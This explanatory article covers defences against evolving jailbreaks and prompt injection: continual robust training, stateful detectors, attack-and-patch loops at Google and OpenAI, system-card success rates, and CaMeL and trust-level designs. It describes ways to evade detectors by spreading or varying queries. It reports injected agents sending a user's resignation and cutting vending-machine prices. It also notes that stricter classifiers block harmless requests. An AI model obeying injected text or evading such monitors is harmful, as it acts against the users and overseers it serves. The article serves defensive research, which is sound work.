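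*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in commercial use that went through six rounds of updates. Software agents watch the traffic it screens and produce a new version when they confirm a failure. The failures included three new jailbreak techniques and three categories of harmful content that the original filter did not cover. The new categories matter because a filter can fail on a plainly worded request if it was not trained to treat the subject as harmful.

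### Adding new attacks without losing old defences

Training on a new attack can weaken a model's resistance to earlier ones. Continual robust training tries to prevent this. The developer trains a model against the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes it whenever a new one appears, with an extra term in the loss that discourages large changes in the output:

loss under known attacks + λ · E[ max over allowed x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ]

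Here h(x) is the list of raw scores the model gives each possible answer, x′ is an altered version of the input x, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. The term is small when no allowed change to x moves the scores far.

This might help with several attacks because keeping the score movements small keeps resistance to those attacks similar. Suppose the loss changes by at most K for each unit that the scores move. If attack A moves the scores by at most a, the loss under A is within Ka of the loss with no attack. If attack B moves them by at most b, the loss under B is within Kb, so the two losses differ by at most K(a + b). But defenders can only measure the movement caused by the attacks they train on, and an unknown attack may cause much more.

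*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested this on image classifiers with many pairs of old and new attacks. The extra term often improved accuracy under the new attack and average accuracy over both, but it clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Its effect on resistance to the first attack was mixed, and that resistance generally fell when the new attack changed every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Replacing the worst-case changes with random noise during fine-tuning usually made the classifiers less robust.

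A model that forgets nothing can still lose to the next new attack, as KataGo did.

### Watching for the search itself

An attacker who refines an attack usually has to send many similar inputs. Stateful detection checks for this series instead of judging each input separately. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful detector for image classifiers in 2019. It stores each account's recent queries and measures the average distance between each new picture and the most similar stored ones. Few ordinary users send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, so a very small average distance suggests an attack in progress. The detector needs no examples of the finished attack, which makes it attractive against new attacks.

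Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Nasr and colleagues allowed one of their searches up to 800 queries per scenario. If a detector bans an account at its 50th similar query, an attacker who stops at 49 on each account needs 17 accounts to send all 800. Comparing queries across accounts would help, but many people legitimately send similar prompts, so false alarms would rise.

Attackers can also make their queries less alike. In 2023 Feng and colleagues adapted existing image attacks to work out how different successive queries had to be to avoid detection. This raised the attacks' success rates against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100%.

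A further problem with language models is that an attacker may need only a few attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* tested a defence that combined warnings in the prompt with a check on the answer. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 9.7% of the time with one fixed prompt and 45.0% with up to ten adaptive attempts. When the attacker could not see the replies and learned only that each attempt had failed, it still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests. A detector that looks for related prompts would have at most ten to work with, all worded differently, and the attacker could send each from a different account.

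An attacker with a copy of the system can practise without the defender seeing. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, refined its attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, then used them on the real machine. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The low success of attacks replayed on other companies' models suggests that a poor copy is less useful. But anyone can download an open-weight model and practise on the exact parameters.

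Prompt injection makes detection even harder, because an attacker can test an email on their own account and send the victim only the finished version. The victim's account then shows no series of attempts.

### Attack-and-patch loops at Google and OpenAI

Large developers now search for new attacks themselves and patch their systems continually. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. A defence cut the success rate of old attacks from 92% to 18%, but newly optimised attacks succeeded 94.6% of the time.

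Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google responds to a new attack on its email and document assistants. Staff reproduce the attack, add it to a catalogue, and generate variants. If the threat is urgent, they can change a setting or block a text pattern, which is faster than retraining a model. They then retrain the filters on some of the variants and test the filters on others, running each simulated attack with and without the new defence. This shows how well a patch covers the known attack, but it is a weaker test of whether the patch will stop the next unknown one.

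OpenAI's loop relies more on a trained attacker. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to hijack the company's browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator several times before committing to it, and can read the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find weaknesses before they do.

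In one case, the attacker planted an email with instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and released it to all Atlas users, but published no success rates.

GPT-Red, from July 2026, extends this work. In a replica of a public competition, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%. Earlier versions had supplied training attacks for each production model since GPT-5.3. One class of attack they found, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

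GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, averaged over single attempts in scenarios held out from training. The model had trained on GPT-Red's injections, so this is good evidence that the patch worked, but weak evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker trained afterwards. Direct injections are also easier for this model to resist than those that arrive through tools and outside content, for which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher attack success.

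### Success rates in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. Figures from different cards are comparable only if the tests allowed the same number of attempts and used the same safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much both can matter. VentureBeat gives these results for prompt injection:

| Where the model worked | Attempts allowed | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
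|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

The safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so the 78.6% success rate suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

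Digital Applied (2026) reports an adaptive attack success rate in coding of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, at 200 attempts per scenario. This looks like a fivefold improvement if both models had the same safeguards. The absolute risk depends on what the percentage measures. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model was very robust. If it is the chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts.

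A developer can also lower attack success rates by making its filters stricter. Anthropic widened the safety margin around harmful requests for Fable 5, so its classifiers block more borderline prompts than they did for earlier models. This helps stop attacks that the classifiers slightly misjudge, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

### Limiting what an injection can do

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to focus on reducing the impact of prompt injections, which it said they might never fully prevent, Tech Digest reported. Simple measures include asking the user to confirm payments and keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. Other designs go further and stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions, even when the model makes mistakes.

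CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a report to the address in Dana's latest email. One language model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the report. A second model reads the email and returns the address, but cannot use tools. An injection in the email therefore cannot add a step that deletes files.

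An attack could still replace Dana's address with the attacker's. To prevent this, the software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends anything, it checks a policy on which data may go to which recipients, and can block the step or ask the user. Neither language model can override this check.

The guarantee holds against newly trained attackers because it does not depend on recognising an attack. It requires a correct policy. It also covers only actions, so an injection could still make a summary of the email false. In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

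Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, applies a similar idea to everything the model reads. Each input gets a trust level from the channel it arrives on. In descending order, the channels are the operator's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents and the web. Two of the rules are

trust(result) = lowest trust among its sources

an action runs only if trust(inputs that control it) ≥ threshold

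Combining a web page with the operator's instructions therefore produces a low-trust result, however official the page sounds. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and proved that the result extends to longer chains. No low-trust input can change the assigned task or authorise an action. The proof assumes the operator labels the channels correctly and nobody has tampered with the code that enforces the rules. It assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is malicious.

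The model's text has no such guarantee. To protect it, the system asks the model to strip commands from untrusted material, then labels what remains by source. With Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of fixed injections resisted from 27% to 94%. Under adaptive attack, with 30 scenarios and up to ten attempts, the share was 87% (95% interval 70% to 95%). In one failure, an injection got the model to answer a request for a summary with a haiku. None of the attacks triggered an unauthorised action.

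With the text defence, performance on questions about articles fell from 77% to 73%, a difference of one task in 30. This doesn't include the loss of usefulness from forbidding actions requested in untrusted text, some of which users want. For example, someone may ask an assistant to follow the booking instructions in an email. A strict system must refuse or ask for confirmation, and a user who approves every step without reading it gives up most of the protection.
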